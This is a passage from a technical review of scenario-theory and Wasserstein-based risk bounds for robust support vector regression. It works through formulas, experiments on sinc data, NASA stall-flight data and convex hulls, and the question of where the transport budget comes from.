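With a transport budget of μ, Markov's inequality at R = √μ shows that the Prohorov distance is at most √μ. For μ = 0.02 this is 0.141, and the ten-point bound becomes 0.3 + 0.141 = 0.441, compared with 0.367 for the best radius. The Prohorov version also depends on the units of the data, because it uses one number as both a length and a probability. Choosing R separately avoids this, since μ/R is a ratio of two lengths.

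Erdoğan and Iyengar (2005), in *On two-stage convex chance constrained problems*, summarise the training method that follows from their analysis. The user draws N samples from the centre and requires the constraint to hold everywhere within s of every sample. For a convex problem with n variables, the optimal decision meets the chance constraint for every distribution in the ball, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the samples, if

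N ≥ (2n/(α − s)) ln(2/(α − s)) + (2/(α − s)) ln(1/β) + 2n.

The sample-size formula uses α − s, where α is the tolerated risk and s is the mass that may travel too far. For example, finding the narrowest band for one input involves three variables (slope, offset and half-width). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the formula gives 324 samples when s = 0 and 725 when s = 0.05, and the number grows without limit as s approaches 0.1.

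*On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) says that each sampled constraint contains infinitely many others and calls the problem intractable. Erdoğan and Iyengar say it can be solved efficiently with suitable norms. For a linear band, Erdoğan and Iyengar are right, because the dual norm reduces the constraints at all points in a ball to a single constraint.

Yan, Parise and Bitar (2022) proved the linking inequality for the type-1 Wasserstein distance in *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments*. Campi and colleagues acknowledge that their own proof closely follows it. Yan and colleagues consider examples that arrive one at a time from a distribution that may drift, and the decision has to suit the next case. The Wasserstein distance between distributions k steps apart is at most μₖ, which is known. Each example gets its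 own radius, and the natural choice for an example k steps old is μₖ/θ, which makes the added term θ for every example.

Their guarantee covers decisions that pass a test on the training data. For at least a fraction 1 − f of the examples, the constraint must hold throughout the ball around the example. (Campi and colleagues describe the result as requiring this of every example, which is the special case f = 0.) If the user chooses among K candidate decisions, then

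N ≥ ln(K/β) / (2(α − f − θ)²)

examples ensure, with probability at least 1 − β, that every candidate passing the test has a risk of at most α in the next case. The tolerated risk α has to cover the examples that fail the test and the mass that travels too far, and what remains is the allowance for sampling error. With α = 0.2, f = 0.05, θ = 0.1, a thousand candidates and β = 0.001, the formula asks for 2,764 examples. A second theorem extends the guarantee to infinitely many candidates, provided that they lie in a bounded set, the constraint changes at a limited rate with the decision, and the test includes a safety margin.

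Steady drift makes the test hard to pass. Suppose the distribution moves by up to 0.001 per step and θ = 0.1, so that an example k steps old has radius 0.01k. No point in the ten-point band is more than 0.4 from the edge, so the ball around any example older than 40 steps extends outside the band. With f = 0.05, the band could pass the test with at most 42 examples, far fewer than the formula requires. Passing with enough examples would require much slower drift or a much wider band.

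The user also has to fix f and the radii in advance, and a band that fails the test has no guarantee. Ordinary training isn't designed to pass the test, since it leaves examples on the edge of the band. Campi and colleagues drop the test and bound the pointwise risk of whatever band the training returns, at any radius the user chooses, and then add μ/R.

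## How is a bound computed from the training data alone?

The linking inequality leaves one unknown, the pointwise adversarial risk under P. A user cannot calculate it directly, because P is unknown and the N training examples may be the only data. Campi and colleagues bound it from those same examples, without setting any aside for testing. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the band, either on the plain examples or on perturbed copies of them.
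2. Choose a radius R and count the adversarial complexity s, which is roughly the number of training examples that are outside the band or within R of its edge.
3. Convert s into an upper bound U(s) on the pointwise adversarial risk at radius R.
4. Add μ/R to obtain an upper bound on the out-of-distribution risk.

### Training on perturbed copies

Plain training has one constraint per example. To make the band more robust, the user can replace each example with M copies, each moved by a different small amount. The constraints become

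|yᵢⱼ − w·uᵢⱼ − b| − γ ≤ ξᵢ, for i = 1, …, N and j = 1, …, M,

where (uᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ) is copy j of example i. All copies of an example share the same ξᵢ, so the penalty depends only on the copy farthest outside the band. In the sinc experiment, M was 5. The copies were the example itself and the highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points of a disk around it. This gave 2,500 constraints but still only 500 variables ξᵢ.

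A few copies generally cannot represent a whole ball, but they can for a linear band if moves are measured in the sum norm or the largest-entry norm. The residual is then largest at a corner of the ball, so copies at all the corners give the same band as the full ball. With ten inputs and one outcome, the ball has 22 corners under the sum norm and 2,048 under the largest-entry norm.

The copies used in training do not have to match the radius R used in the count. A user can train on plain examples and then calculate the bound for any radius, or train on copies that lie farther out than R. The user can therefore look for the best radius without retraining.

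### Counting the adversarial complexity

A training example adds one to s if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- the ball of radius R around it extends outside the band;
- one of its training copies lies exactly on the edge of the band;
- one of its training copies lies outside the band.

In plain training, the only copy is the example itself. An example that meets several conditions still counts once.

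For a linear band with plain training and a radius R above zero, the count s is the number of examples whose distance to the edge is less than R. This includes examples on the edge, because any ball around them extends outside the band. The sorted list of distances used in the nearest-first plan therefore gives s for every such R. The separate condition for copies on the edge matters when R is zero or when the user trains on copies outside the ball.

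Examples on the edge of the band have to count because of overfitting. Training fits the band closely to the examples, so the share left outside understates the risk. In the sinc experiment with ρ = 4, the band contained all 500 examples, but seven lay on its edge. If the user had trained without one of these seven, the new band would have left it out, so similar new cases may fall outside the band.

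Without an adversary, the complexity is the number of examples on or outside the edge. Campi and Garatti (2020) proved the corresponding bounds for support vector regression in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, an early version of *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation*. They point out that two solutions can leave the same number of examples outside the edge and still have quite different risks, a difference that the complexity captures.

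In effect, s is a leave-one-out count, the number of examples that would fail the same test if the user trained the band on the other N − 1. Leave-one-out testing normally requires N rounds of training, but computing s requires only one.

### From a count to a bound

The bounds come from an equation that compares the observed count with binomial probabilities. Let v be a candidate value for the risk, and let B(n, v) be the probability of exactly s errors in n independent cases that each have error probability v. (It is zero if n is less than s.) For s below N, the equation is

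B(N, v) = (β/2) × [average of B(n, v) for n from 0 to N − 1] + (β/2) × [average of B(n, v) for n from N + 1 to 4N].

The upper bound U(s) is the largest v that solves the equation. The lower bound is the other positive solution, or zero if there is none. If s equals N, the upper bound is 1. Campi and colleagues write the equation as a polynomial in t = 1 − v and omit the common factor vˢ, but the bounds are the same.

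The left-hand side is largest at v = s/N and falls quickly on either side. The right-hand side is very small because β is, so the two bounds enclose the values of v for which the observed count is not extremely improbable. For N = 500, s = 24 and β = 10⁻⁴, U(s) is 0.108. At that risk, the probability of exactly 24 errors in 500 cases would be just under one in a million.

An explicit formula shows how the bound behaves without solving the equation. Campi and Garatti derived it in *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023), which also gives a numerical procedure for the exact solutions:

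U(s) ≤ s/N + (2√(s+1)/N)(√ln(s+1) + 4) + 2√(s+1)·√ln(1/β)/N + ln(1/β)/N.

The first term is the observed share, and the others allow for sampling error. As N grows, this allowance shrinks as 1/N if s stays fixed, and as √(ln N/N) if s grows in proportion to N. A similar formula bounds the lower limit from below, so both limits approach s/N. The following values are calculated from the equation and the formula with β = 10⁻⁴ and s/N fixed at 0.048.

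| N | s | Lower bound | U(s) | Explicit formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 0.016 | 0.108 | 0.243 |
| 5,000 | 240 | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.108 |
| 50,000 | 2,400 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.067 |

The explicit formula more than doubles the bound at N = 500, so it is useful for understanding the rate but not for calculating a bound from a small training set.

Requiring high confidence raises the bound only slightly, because β enters through a logarithm. When N is 500, reducing β from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ raises U(24) from 0.108 to 0.122. Using the same data for training and assessment also raises the bound only slightly. If a fixed band mispredicted 24 out of 500 fresh cases, the standard binomial upper limit at β = 10⁻⁴ would be 0.094, compared with 0.108 here.

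The logarithm of N in the convergence rate may be avoidable. *Learning by Compression* (2026) studies methods whose result depends on a small subset of the data. It also estimates the risk as the size of that subset divided by N, plus a margin. According to its subtitle, such estimates attain the rate of the law of large numbers.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems for support vector regression assume that the training examples are independent draws from P and that the outcome has a probability density given the inputs. P can otherwise be any distribution, and the user does not have to know it. Training must also return a single solution. The weights w are always unique, and if several values of γ and b are equally good, a tie-break rule selects the smallest γ and then the b closest to zero.

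| Result | Additional condition | Guarantee, with probability at least 1 − β |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | All training copies lie within the tested region | Pointwise adversarial risk is between the lower bound and U(s) |
| Theorem 2 | None; copies may lie anywhere | Pointwise adversarial risk is at most U(s) |
| Theorem 5 | W(P, P′) ≤ μ, with μ known, and the region is a ball of radius R > 0 | Out-of-distribution risk is at most U(s) + μ/R |

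The probability refers to the draw of the training set. With β = 10⁻⁴, at most one training set in 10,000 leads to a false bound.

The regions can have any shape in Theorems 1 and 2, but they must be balls in Theorem 5 because the proof of its μ/R term separates moves by length. Theorem 5 also applies outside regression, to any convex training program of the same relaxed form. In that general setting, the density assumption becomes the requirement that, for every fixed decision, a newly drawn case has zero probability of putting a copy exactly on the border.

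Theorem 2 has no lower bound because s can count examples whose balls stay inside the band. Suppose a user trains on copies 0.05 away and tests a radius of 0.02. An example with a copy outside the band adds to s even if its ball of radius 0.02 is entirely inside. The equation therefore bounds the probability that the ball or a copy leaves the band, which is at least as large as the pointwise risk. An upper bound on this probability is also an upper bound on the pointwise risk, but a lower bound on it could exceed the pointwise risk.

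Theorem 5 gives no lower bound either, because P′ may produce fewer errors than P. But the worst-case risk cannot be below the risk under P, so for a plainly trained band, Theorem 1 with R = 0 gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk. In the sinc experiment with ρ = 0.05, where 21 examples lay on or outside the edge, this bound is 0.013.

The guarantee adapts to the training set, since a band with a low count gets a low bound. Yan and colleagues instead fix the tolerated risk in advance, so every band that passes their test gets the same guarantee, no matter how easily it passes.

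### Adversaries that see the band or the training data

Like the linking inequality, the bound U(s) + μ/R limits the worst-case risk and holds even if the adversary chooses P′ after seeing the trained band. Only the U(s) term depends on chance, and it does not depend on P′.

Campi and colleagues cover one kind of tampering with the training data, in which a fixed rule moves each example by at most h before training. The altered examples are still independent draws from one distribution, and each genuine case is within h of its altered version. The pointwise risk at radius h, computed from the altered data, therefore bounds the risk on genuine cases without a μ/R term. This argument fails if an attacker sees the whole training set before altering it, because the examples are then no longer independent.

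### Support elements and the proof

A training example is a support element if removing it changes the decision. The proof shows that the number of support elements equals s with probability one, then applies a general theorem that Garatti and Campi published in *Mathematical Programming*.

The general theorem applies to decisions with three properties. The decision does not depend on the order of the examples. It stays the same when we add examples that already satisfy its requirements, and it changes when we add an example that violates them.

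The trained band alone can lack the last property, because a new example may fall outside the band and raise the total penalty without moving the optimum. Campi and colleagues therefore define the decision as the band together with a list of the training examples that violate it, meaning those whose region or copies extend outside the band. A new violating example that does not move the band still changes the decision by lengthening the list.

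The examples then fall into three groups:

- If the region stays in the band and all the copies are strictly inside, the example's constraints have no effect on the optimum. Removing it changes neither the band nor the list, so it is not a support element.
- If the region or a copy extends outside, the example is on the list. Removing it changes the band or shortens the list, so it is a support element.
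- If nothing extends outside but a copy touches the edge, the example is a support element with probability one. Otherwise, the band trained without it would pass exactly through one of its copies. That band is independent of the removed example, whose outcome has a density, so such a coincidence has probability zero.

The number of support elements indicates the risk of a violation because any training example could equally well have been the new case. Suppose the user draws N + 1 examples and trains on the first N. The last example violates the resulting decision exactly when adding it to the training set would change that decision, which makes it a support element of the full set. By symmetry, all N + 1 examples are equally likely to be support elements, so the average probability of a violation after training on N examples equals the average number of support elements among N + 1 examples,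 divided by N + 1.

This symmetry argument concerns an average over many training sets, but a user has only one. The general theorem is stronger because it guarantees that the violation probability lies between the two bounds for all but a fraction β of training sets.

### When outcomes have no density

The density assumption rules out coincidences that would make the support elements misleading. Campi and Garatti describe one in two-label classification. If all the training labels happen to be the same, a support vector machine returns w = 0 for the full data and for any non-empty subset. With two or more examples, removing one therefore doesn't change the classifier, although removing all of them might. They handle such cases separately, and their guarantee for classification holds with probability 1 − 3β instead of 1 − β.

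In regression, the assumption fails if the outcomes are counts or rounded readings. Adding a small continuous random number to each outcome before training restores the density. If these numbers are at most 0.0001 in absolute value, and a unit change in the outcome counts as a distance of one, the distance to P′ grows by at most 0.0001. The user can add this amount to μ.

Some results hold without this kind of assumption. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) reports that earlier work extended part of the theory to degenerate problems, though with much more complex proofs. The complexity is also harder to count in such problems. *Scen-Opt* searches for the violated constraints plus a subset of the active ones just large enough to reproduce the solution. Its count can exceed the true complexity, which makes the bound looser but still valid, because U(s) increases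 with s.

### Checking that a ball lies inside the band

To count s, the user must check whether the ball around each example stays inside the band. For a linear band, the ball stays inside if the example is inside and its distance to the edge is at least R. Campi and colleagues find the same distance by computing the nearest points on the upper and lower edges, which requires solving two convex programs per example.

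With a kernel, the edge can curve, and finding its nearest point may be a non-convex problem. A solver can then stop at a point that is only locally nearest and overestimate the distance. The user would then count too few examples, and the bound could be false. For some polynomial bands, global methods avoid this problem. Campi and colleagues also suggest checking a grid of points in the ball, but this is approximate, since a coarse grid can miss where the ball crosses the edge.

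A safer alternative is to bound the regression function's slope, which gives a minimum distance from each example to the edge. Counting every example whose minimum distance is below R, along with those on or outside the edge, can overstate s but not understate it. For a Gaussian kernel, ‖w‖ and σ give a slope bound without any search. If the bound is loose, the count may include many examples that are actually safe.

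### Trying several radii

The best radius is hard to predict, so Campi and colleagues suggest trying h different radii and keeping the lowest total. Each bound fails with probability at most β, so the probability that any of the h bounds fails is at most hβ. The bound the user keeps therefore holds with confidence at least 1 − hβ.

The user has to fix the list of radii before looking at the data, but the list can be long. Testing thirty radii with an overall failure probability of 10⁻⁴ requires β = 10⁻⁴/30 for each. With N = 500, this raises U(24) from 0.108 to 0.118. The same correction applies to choosing ρ, so a user who trains with ten values of ρ and tests thirty radii for each must divide the failure probability among 300 bounds.

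### Follow-up work

In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) apply the method to systems that move through a sequence of states, such as a vehicle. For each time step, they train a set that should contain the state. Each data point is a whole trajectory, which counts as an error if the state falls outside its set at any step. The complexity is then a number of trajectories, and U(s) + μ/R bounds the highest error probability over the Wasserstein ball.

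Pantazis and Chong caution that μ/R can become large when the distributions differ substantially, unless the user adjusts R. In one of their simulations the budget μ is 0.0243, so keeping μ/R to at most 0.1 would require a radius R of at least 0.243, about eight times the perturbation of 0.03 in their other simulation. As a next step, they suggest training that accounts for the Wasserstein ball directly.

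They cite the 2025 paper by Campi and colleagues as a preprint, and the bibliography dblp also lists it as one. The paper's extension to adversaries may therefore not have passed peer review, though the general theorem it relies on has.

### Illustration with 500 examples

This calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that a band trained on N = 500 examples has s = 24 at radius R = 0.05, and that the user chooses β = 10⁻⁴ and a budget of μ = 0.001. (The count of 24 does occur in the sinc experiment, but for disks whose radii vary up to 0.05. A fixed radius of 0.05 could give a higher count.)

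The upper bound on the pointwise risk is U(24) = 0.11, and the added term is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, so the total is 0.13. With 99.99% confidence, the band mispredicts at most 13% of outcomes under any distribution within 0.001 of P. About 5 of these 13 percentage points come from the observed share of 24 in 500, about 6 from the allowance for sampling error, and 2 from the allowance for long moves.

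## How tight are the bounds in the published experiments?

Campi and colleagues report three experiments that show how tight their bounds are. The sinc and flight experiments use regression bands but test only U(s), the bound on the pointwise adversarial risk. The third experiment uses the convex hull of random points and tests the full transport bound, U(s) + μ/R, which was about 1.8 times the error that a nearly optimal adversary could cause.

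### Five bands for the sinc data

Campi and colleagues trained five bands on the 500 sinc points, whose noise varies with the input, using a Gaussian kernel with σ = 2. The adversary may move each point anywhere within a disk of radius |cos(3u/2 + π/3)|/20, where u is the input, so no point moves more than 0.05.

Bands 1 and 2 come from plain training. Bands 3 and 4 come from training on five copies of each example, with the outer four on the disk's rim. Band 5 also uses five copies, but the outer four are 1.5 times as far out. All the bounds use β = 10⁻⁴.

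| Band | ρ | Half-width γ | Complexity, no attack | Bounds on risk | Adversarial complexity | Bounds on pointwise adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain) | 4 | 0.3765 | 7 | 0 to 0.055 | 24 | 0.016 to 0.11 |
| 2 (plain) | 0.05 | 0.1998 | 21 | 0.013 to 0.099 | 67 | 0.072 to 0.22 |
| 3 (copies on the rim) | 4 | 0.4256 | 3 | at most 0.039 | 7 | 0 to 0.055 |
| 4 (copies on the rim) | 0.05 | 0.2472 | 25 | at most 0.11 | 32 | 0.025 to 0.13 |
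| 5 (copies beyond the rim) | 4 | 0.4596 | 4 | at most 0.044 | 4 | at most 0.044 |

Training on copies lowers the adversarial bound considerably and widens the band moderately. With ρ = 4, band 3 is 13% wider than band 1, and its upper bound is half as high. With ρ = 0.05, band 4 is 24% wider than band 2, and the bound falls from 0.22 to 0.13. Band 5 is 8% wider than band 3 and lowers the bound by a further 20%.

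The paper reports that going from band 3 to band 4 reduces the width by about 58%. Its table shows a fall from 0.4256 to 0.2472, which makes band 4 58% as wide as band 3, a reduction of 42%. The same change raises the upper bound on the pointwise adversarial risk by a factor of about 2.4.

Band 4 is 34% narrower than band 1, and its adversarial bound is only slightly higher, at 0.13 instead of 0.11. A user who expects attacks of this size may therefore do better to train on copies with a small ρ than to enclose all the plain examples with a large one.

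Band 3 shows why the count has to be based on whole disks. None of its training copies lie outside the band, and only three examples have a copy on the edge, but seven disks extend outside because a disk can cross the edge between two copies. The adversarial complexity is therefore 7, whereas counting from the copies alone would have given 3.

The count can also make the upper bound too high. Without an attack, band 4 is wider than band 2 but has a higher upper bound (0.11 against 0.099). Its complexity of 25 counts 19 examples with a copy outside the band and six with a copy on the edge, though some of the examples may be safely inside even when their copies are not. Campi and colleagues acknowledge that the upper bound can be conservative in such cases.

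The upper bound is looser, relative to the observed share of examples, when the adversarial complexity is lower. For band 2, the complexity is 13.4% of the examples, and the bound is 1.6 times that share. For band 5, the complexity is 0.8% of the examples, and the bound is 5.5 times that share. When the count is this low, most of the bound is an allowance for sampling error.

The true risk of the five bands remains unknown. Because the data are synthetic, Campi and colleagues could easily have estimated it by drawing thousands of new points and counting how many of their disks extend outside each band. They use this experiment to illustrate the method and the flight data to validate it.

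They also kept bands 2 and 4 fixed, multiplied all the radii by a common factor, and plotted the upper bound against that factor. A user can see from the curve how strong an attack can get before a band's bound passes a chosen limit, or whether the bound jumps at some strength. The user has to divide the failure probability among the bounds, as when trying several radii.

### Flight data from a scaled aircraft

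Loss of control in flight is the largest category of fatal accidents for commercial jets. NASA made its stall flights to study this problem, using a twin-turbine model at 5.5% scale. The outcome is the lift coefficient, and the two inputs are the angle of attack and the sideslip angle (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from one side).

Campi and colleagues drew the 1,350 training examples at random from the 36,006 readings of twelve flights. One test set comes from the remaining readings of those flights and the other from four other flights. Random drawing makes the training examples approximately independent, but the bounds on ordinary risk then apply to other readings from those twelve flights, not to new flights.

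An ellipsoid around each reading represents the variation between flights. It extends 0.2 in angle of attack, 0.02 in lift coefficient, and 0.5 plus half the angle's absolute value in sideslip angle. According to Campi and colleagues, separate studies showed that differences between flights typically stay within this ellipsoid. Both bands are fourth-degree polynomials and enclose all their training data. The robust band was trained on 15 copies of each example, placed on the surface of that example's ellipsoid.

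| | Plain band | Robust band |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width γ | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Complexity, no attack | 16 | 14 |
| Bounds on risk | 0.27% to 3.17% | at most 2.93% |
| Mispredicted, same twelve flights | 1.36% | 0.20% |
| Adversarial complexity | 108 | 14 |
| Bounds on pointwise adversarial risk | 4.8% to 12.0% | 0.20% to 2.93% |
| Mispredicted, four other flights | 1.92% | 0.34% |
| Four times the previous row | 7.7% | 1.36% |

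The robust band is 18% wider, and its upper bound on the pointwise adversarial risk is about a quarter of the plain band's. Errors on the four other flights fell even more, from 96 to 17 out of 5,000. This is good evidence that training on copies helps with real variation between flights, though it comes from one aircraft and four flights.

The ordinary bounds can be checked directly on the same-flight test set. The plain band's observed error rate lies between its two bounds, and the upper bound is 2.3 times that rate. The robust band's upper bound is about 15 times its observed error rate, because copies on the edge again raise the count.

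The check on the adversarial bounds is much weaker. Campi and colleagues wanted to treat matching readings from the four other flights as four draws from one ellipsoid, and to count an error if any of them fell outside. They could not match the readings in practice, so they multiplied the misprediction rate by four. They point out that this counts an ellipsoid twice if two of its four readings fall outside, which makes the estimate too high. They also point out that four readings cannot cover a whole ellipsoid, which makes it too low. They hoped the two errors would roughly cancel.

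The factor of four is the number of flights left over for testing. At the same misprediction rate, the estimate for the plain band would have been 3.8% with two test flights, which is below the lower bound, and 15.4% with eight, which is above the upper bound. The estimate would have fallen inside the interval with any number of test flights from three to six for the plain band, and from one to eight for the robust band. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the adversarial bounds are accurate.

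Campi and colleagues could have directly estimated the probability that the theorem bounds, using the 5,000 test readings from the same twelve flights, which come from the same source as the training data. The estimate would be the share of these readings whose ellipsoids extend outside the band. The ellipsoids have an explicit formula, and Campi and colleagues already had a way to check whether one extends outside a polynomial band, because they needed it to count the adversarial complexity.

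The four other flights provide a valid one-sided check. If the ellipsoids contain the differences between flights, the misprediction rate on new flights should not exceed the pointwise adversarial risk, apart from sampling error. Both bands pass, with misprediction rates of 1.92% and 0.34% against upper bounds of 12.0% and 2.93%, respectively. These gaps do not show that the bounds are loose, because ordinary variation between flights does not necessarily push readings in the most harmful direction.

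### The convex hull of points in a disk

The only numerical test of the transport bound replaces the band with a convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training points. Campi and colleagues drew points uniformly from a disk of radius 1 and counted a new point as an error if it fell outside the hull. The theorem applies because the hull is the solution of a training program of the same form as the one for regression, with the perimeter of the set as the main term to minimize and a large penalty for points left outside.

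The experimenters chose the budget μ themselves, computed the bound for a list of radii, and kept the lowest total. Since they knew P, they could also construct shifted distributions within the budget and calculate the resulting risk.

The first shift moves all the mass in a ring along the edge of the disk out to the rim, with the ring just wide enough to use the whole budget. Much of that mass was already outside the hull, so moving it gains nothing. The second shift takes mass from just inside the hull and moves it radially outwards to just beyond the hull's edge. Here the adversary has seen the hull, which the theorem allows.

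| | N = 500, μ = 0.001 | N = 2,000, μ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Radii tried | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Best radius R | 0.023 (23μ) | 0.0061 (61μ) |
| U(s) | 0.1653 | 0.0498 |
| μ/R | 0.0435 | 0.0164 |
| Bound | 0.2088 | 0.0662 |
| Risk after emptying the ring | 0.0719 | 0.0259 |
| Risk after moving mass over the hull's edge | 0.1178 | 0.0374 |

The second shift, which Campi and colleagues describe only as an attempt to get closer to the worst case, is very nearly the nearest-first plan. That plan is optimal for any set, not just for bands. The only difference is that the shift moves mass along the radius instead of straight towards the nearest side of the hull. With hundreds of points, the hull is almost round, so the two directions nearly coincide. The values 0.1178 and 0.0374 should therefore be close to the true worst-case risks. The bound is 1.77 times these values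 in both experiments.

Most of the excess seems to come from the limited sample. The following breakdown is calculated from the published numbers and does not appear in the paper. Solving the equation for U(s) for s gives s = 44 in the first experiment, or 8.8% of the points. The bound of 0.2088 thus consists of 0.088 for the observed share, 0.077 for sampling error and 0.043 for long moves.

The square-root rule for small budgets shows how much the linking inequality adds by itself. The uniform distribution has density 1/π and the hull's perimeter is a little under 2π, so the mass inside the hull within a small distance t of its edge is about 2t. This makes the worst-case rise in risk about √(4μ), or 0.063. Subtracting this from 0.1178 gives a risk of about 0.055 before the shift.

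If P were known exactly, the pointwise adversarial risk at R = 0.023 would be about 0.10, and adding μ/R would give a bound of about 0.144. The linking inequality accounts for about 0.026 of the gap between the worst case (0.1178) and the bound (0.2088), and the finite sample accounts for the remaining 0.065, or about 70%. The finite sample also accounts for about 70% of the gap at N = 2,000. With unlimited data and the same radii, the bound would be about 1.2 times the worst case in both experiments.

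Each experiment uses a single draw of points from one simple distribution. As Campi and colleagues note, the bound must hold for every P and with high confidence, so some excess is unavoidable. The ratio would differ for other distributions and sample sizes. But the bound depends on the shape of the set only through the count s, and the worst-case risk depends only on how the distances to the edge are distributed. A regression band with a similar distribution of distances would therefore have a similar ratio.

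### No regression band with a measured budget

Campi and colleagues never apply the transport bound to a regression predictor with a measured μ. They chose the budget in the hull experiment themselves, and the sinc and flight experiments have no transport budget.

The published sinc counts do not give a transport bound, because the term μ/R needs one fixed radius but the disks shrink to zero at some inputs.

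The flight counts can be used if a change of 0.2 in the angle of attack, 0.5 in the sideslip angle or 0.02 in the lift coefficient counts as a distance of 1, and distances combine as in the Euclidean norm. Every ellipsoid then contains a ball of radius 1, so the count for that ball is at most 14 for the robust band. With R = 1, the transport bound is at most 2.93% + μ.

Keeping the bound below 10% requires a budget of at most about 0.07. If only the lift coefficient changed, that budget would let it move by an average of 0.0014. An average move of half the ellipsoid's size would raise the bound to 53%, even though the ellipsoid is supposed to contain typical differences between flights. The distance between the two pooled distributions may be much smaller than the differences between individual readings, but nobody has published a measurement of that distance for these flights.

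### Tests of Wasserstein-robust regression

Training against a Wasserstein ball has a longer experimental record than the bound on misprediction, but little of it concerns support vector regression. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, who proved the formula for the worst-case mean loss, tested only classifiers, using handwritten digits, photographs, ten small standard datasets and a synthetic problem with 20 inputs.

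They came closest to testing tightness in an experiment on the synthetic problem. For a classifier trained on 100 examples, they calculated the lowest and highest misclassification probabilities over a Wasserstein ball around the training data. With a radius of about 0.009, the 95% confidence interval for the true risk ran from 0.008 to 0.162. The ball allowed for sampling error, since the test data came from the same distribution as the training data.

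They also derived an interval for regression, the mean absolute residual plus or minus μ‖(w, −1)‖\*, cut off at zero. In the ten-point example with μ = 0.02, it runs from 0.22 to 0.27. They report no experiment with it.

Chen and Paschalidis (2018), in *A Robust Learning Approach for Regression Models Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested regression with the absolute loss, which is the support vector regression loss with ε = 0, and obtained the same penalty. Their application was finding patients who receive unusually high radiation doses in CT scans. They assumed that a small share of the training data comes from an outlying distribution and tried to recover the relationship in the rest. On synthetic data, their method predicted more accurately than the regression methods they compared it with, and detected outliers better than M-estimation, a standard technique that gives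 large residuals less weight. These outliers are in the training data, whereas a transport budget for a trained band concerns changes after training.

Searches found no 2025 or 2026 test of Wasserstein-robust support vector regression on shifted data. The simulations of quantile regression and adversarial training from 2025 and 2026 used unshifted test data. The closest result is a comparison in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) that uses the squared loss and varies the probability of a shift.

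| Shift probability | Ordinary training | Wasserstein-robust training | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.088 | 0.973 | 9.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.117 | 1.009 | 8.4% |
| 0.10 | 1.149 | 1.068 | 5.5% |
| 0.15 | 1.197 | 1.116 | 5.5% |
| 0.20 | 1.237 | 1.148 | 6.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.290 | 1.217 | 4.8% |

Robust training had the lower error in every row, but its advantage was largest with no shift and had roughly halved by the last row. This suggests that much of the benefit came from less overfitting, which any good penalty can provide, rather than from protection against the shift.

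In *Noise Tolerance of Distributionally Robust Learning*, Dakhmouche et al. (2026) argue that Wasserstein-robust learning does not improve robustness when the regression function is not convex or Lipschitz. They propose a different loss and test it on physical simulations and electricity-grid data. Their objection does not affect linear predictors, which are both convex and Lipschitz. It could matter for polynomial bands like those in the flight experiment, which in general are not convex and are Lipschitz only when the inputs are bounded.

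## Where does the budget come from?

The user needs to know μ to apply the bound U(s) + μ/R, but training data from P do not show how far P′ will be from P. Some published results give a radius that depends mainly on the sample size, but that radius accounts for sampling error rather than a shift from P to P′.

### The centre of the ball

Let P be the distribution that produced the N training examples, and let P̂ be the empirical distribution, which gives each example mass 1/N. A ball centred on P̂ can cover sampling error, the difference between the two, while a ball centred on P covers a later shift from P to P′. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues centre their ball on P̂ and prove guarantees for new cases from P. They contrast this with work by Lee and Raginsky, who centred the ball on P because their training and test data could differ. In the theorem of Campi and colleagues, U(s) accounts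 for sampling error and μ measures only the shift.

A ball centred on the examples has to allow for both if it is to contain P′. By the triangle inequality,

W(P̂, P′) ≤ W(P̂, P) + W(P, P′) ≤ sampling radius + μ.

No radius smaller than the sum of the two distances, from P̂ to P and from P to P′, is safe in general. Suppose the input never varies and the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but only 47% of the examples have outcome 1. The distance from P̂ to P is then 0.03. If a drifting sensor later adds 0.02 to every outcome, the mean outcome is 0.52 under P′, compared with 0.47 in the sample, and P′ lies exactly 0.05 from P̂.

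Corrupted training data add to the distance the budget must cover. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* gives an example in which each recorded outcome is the true outcome plus an error g(u) that depends on the inputs u. Least squares then learns the true function plus g, and more examples do not remove the error. The average size of g bounds the distance between the clean and corrupted distributions, so a user can add it to the budget.

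### How far a sample lies from its source

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues take their sampling radius from a theorem by Fournier and Guillin. It requires light tails, a condition that bounded and normally distributed data meet. With n inputs (n at least 2) and a large enough N, the ball around P̂ contains P with probability at least 1 − η if its radius is

(log(c₁/η) / (c₂N))^(1/(n+1)).

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the tails of P, the norm and n, and the theorem does not give their values. Halving the radius takes 2^(n+1) times as many examples, which is 8 times as many with two inputs and 2,048 times as many with ten. The paper's text gives 2ⁿ, which does not match its formula. No faster rate holds for all distributions, although the radius shrinks faster in special cases, such as when P has finitely many possible values.

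A volume argument shows what this means in numbers. Suppose that the inputs and the outcome are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the largest entry measures each move. Let D = n + 1. The places within t of one example fill a cube with sides of length 2t, so at most N(2t)^D of P's mass lies within t of any example, and the rest has to travel farther. Integrating over t gives, for every possible sample,

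W(P̂, P) ≥ D / (2(D + 1)N^(1/D)).

| Inputs | Smallest possible distance, N = 500 | Smallest possible distance, N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

With ten inputs, a single point at the centre of the cube is 0.46 from P, and 500 examples cannot halve that distance. A radius of 0.26 also makes the worst-case risk useless, because it lets the adversary move all the mass out of any band that covers up to half of the outcome's range.

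### An interval for the mean absolute error

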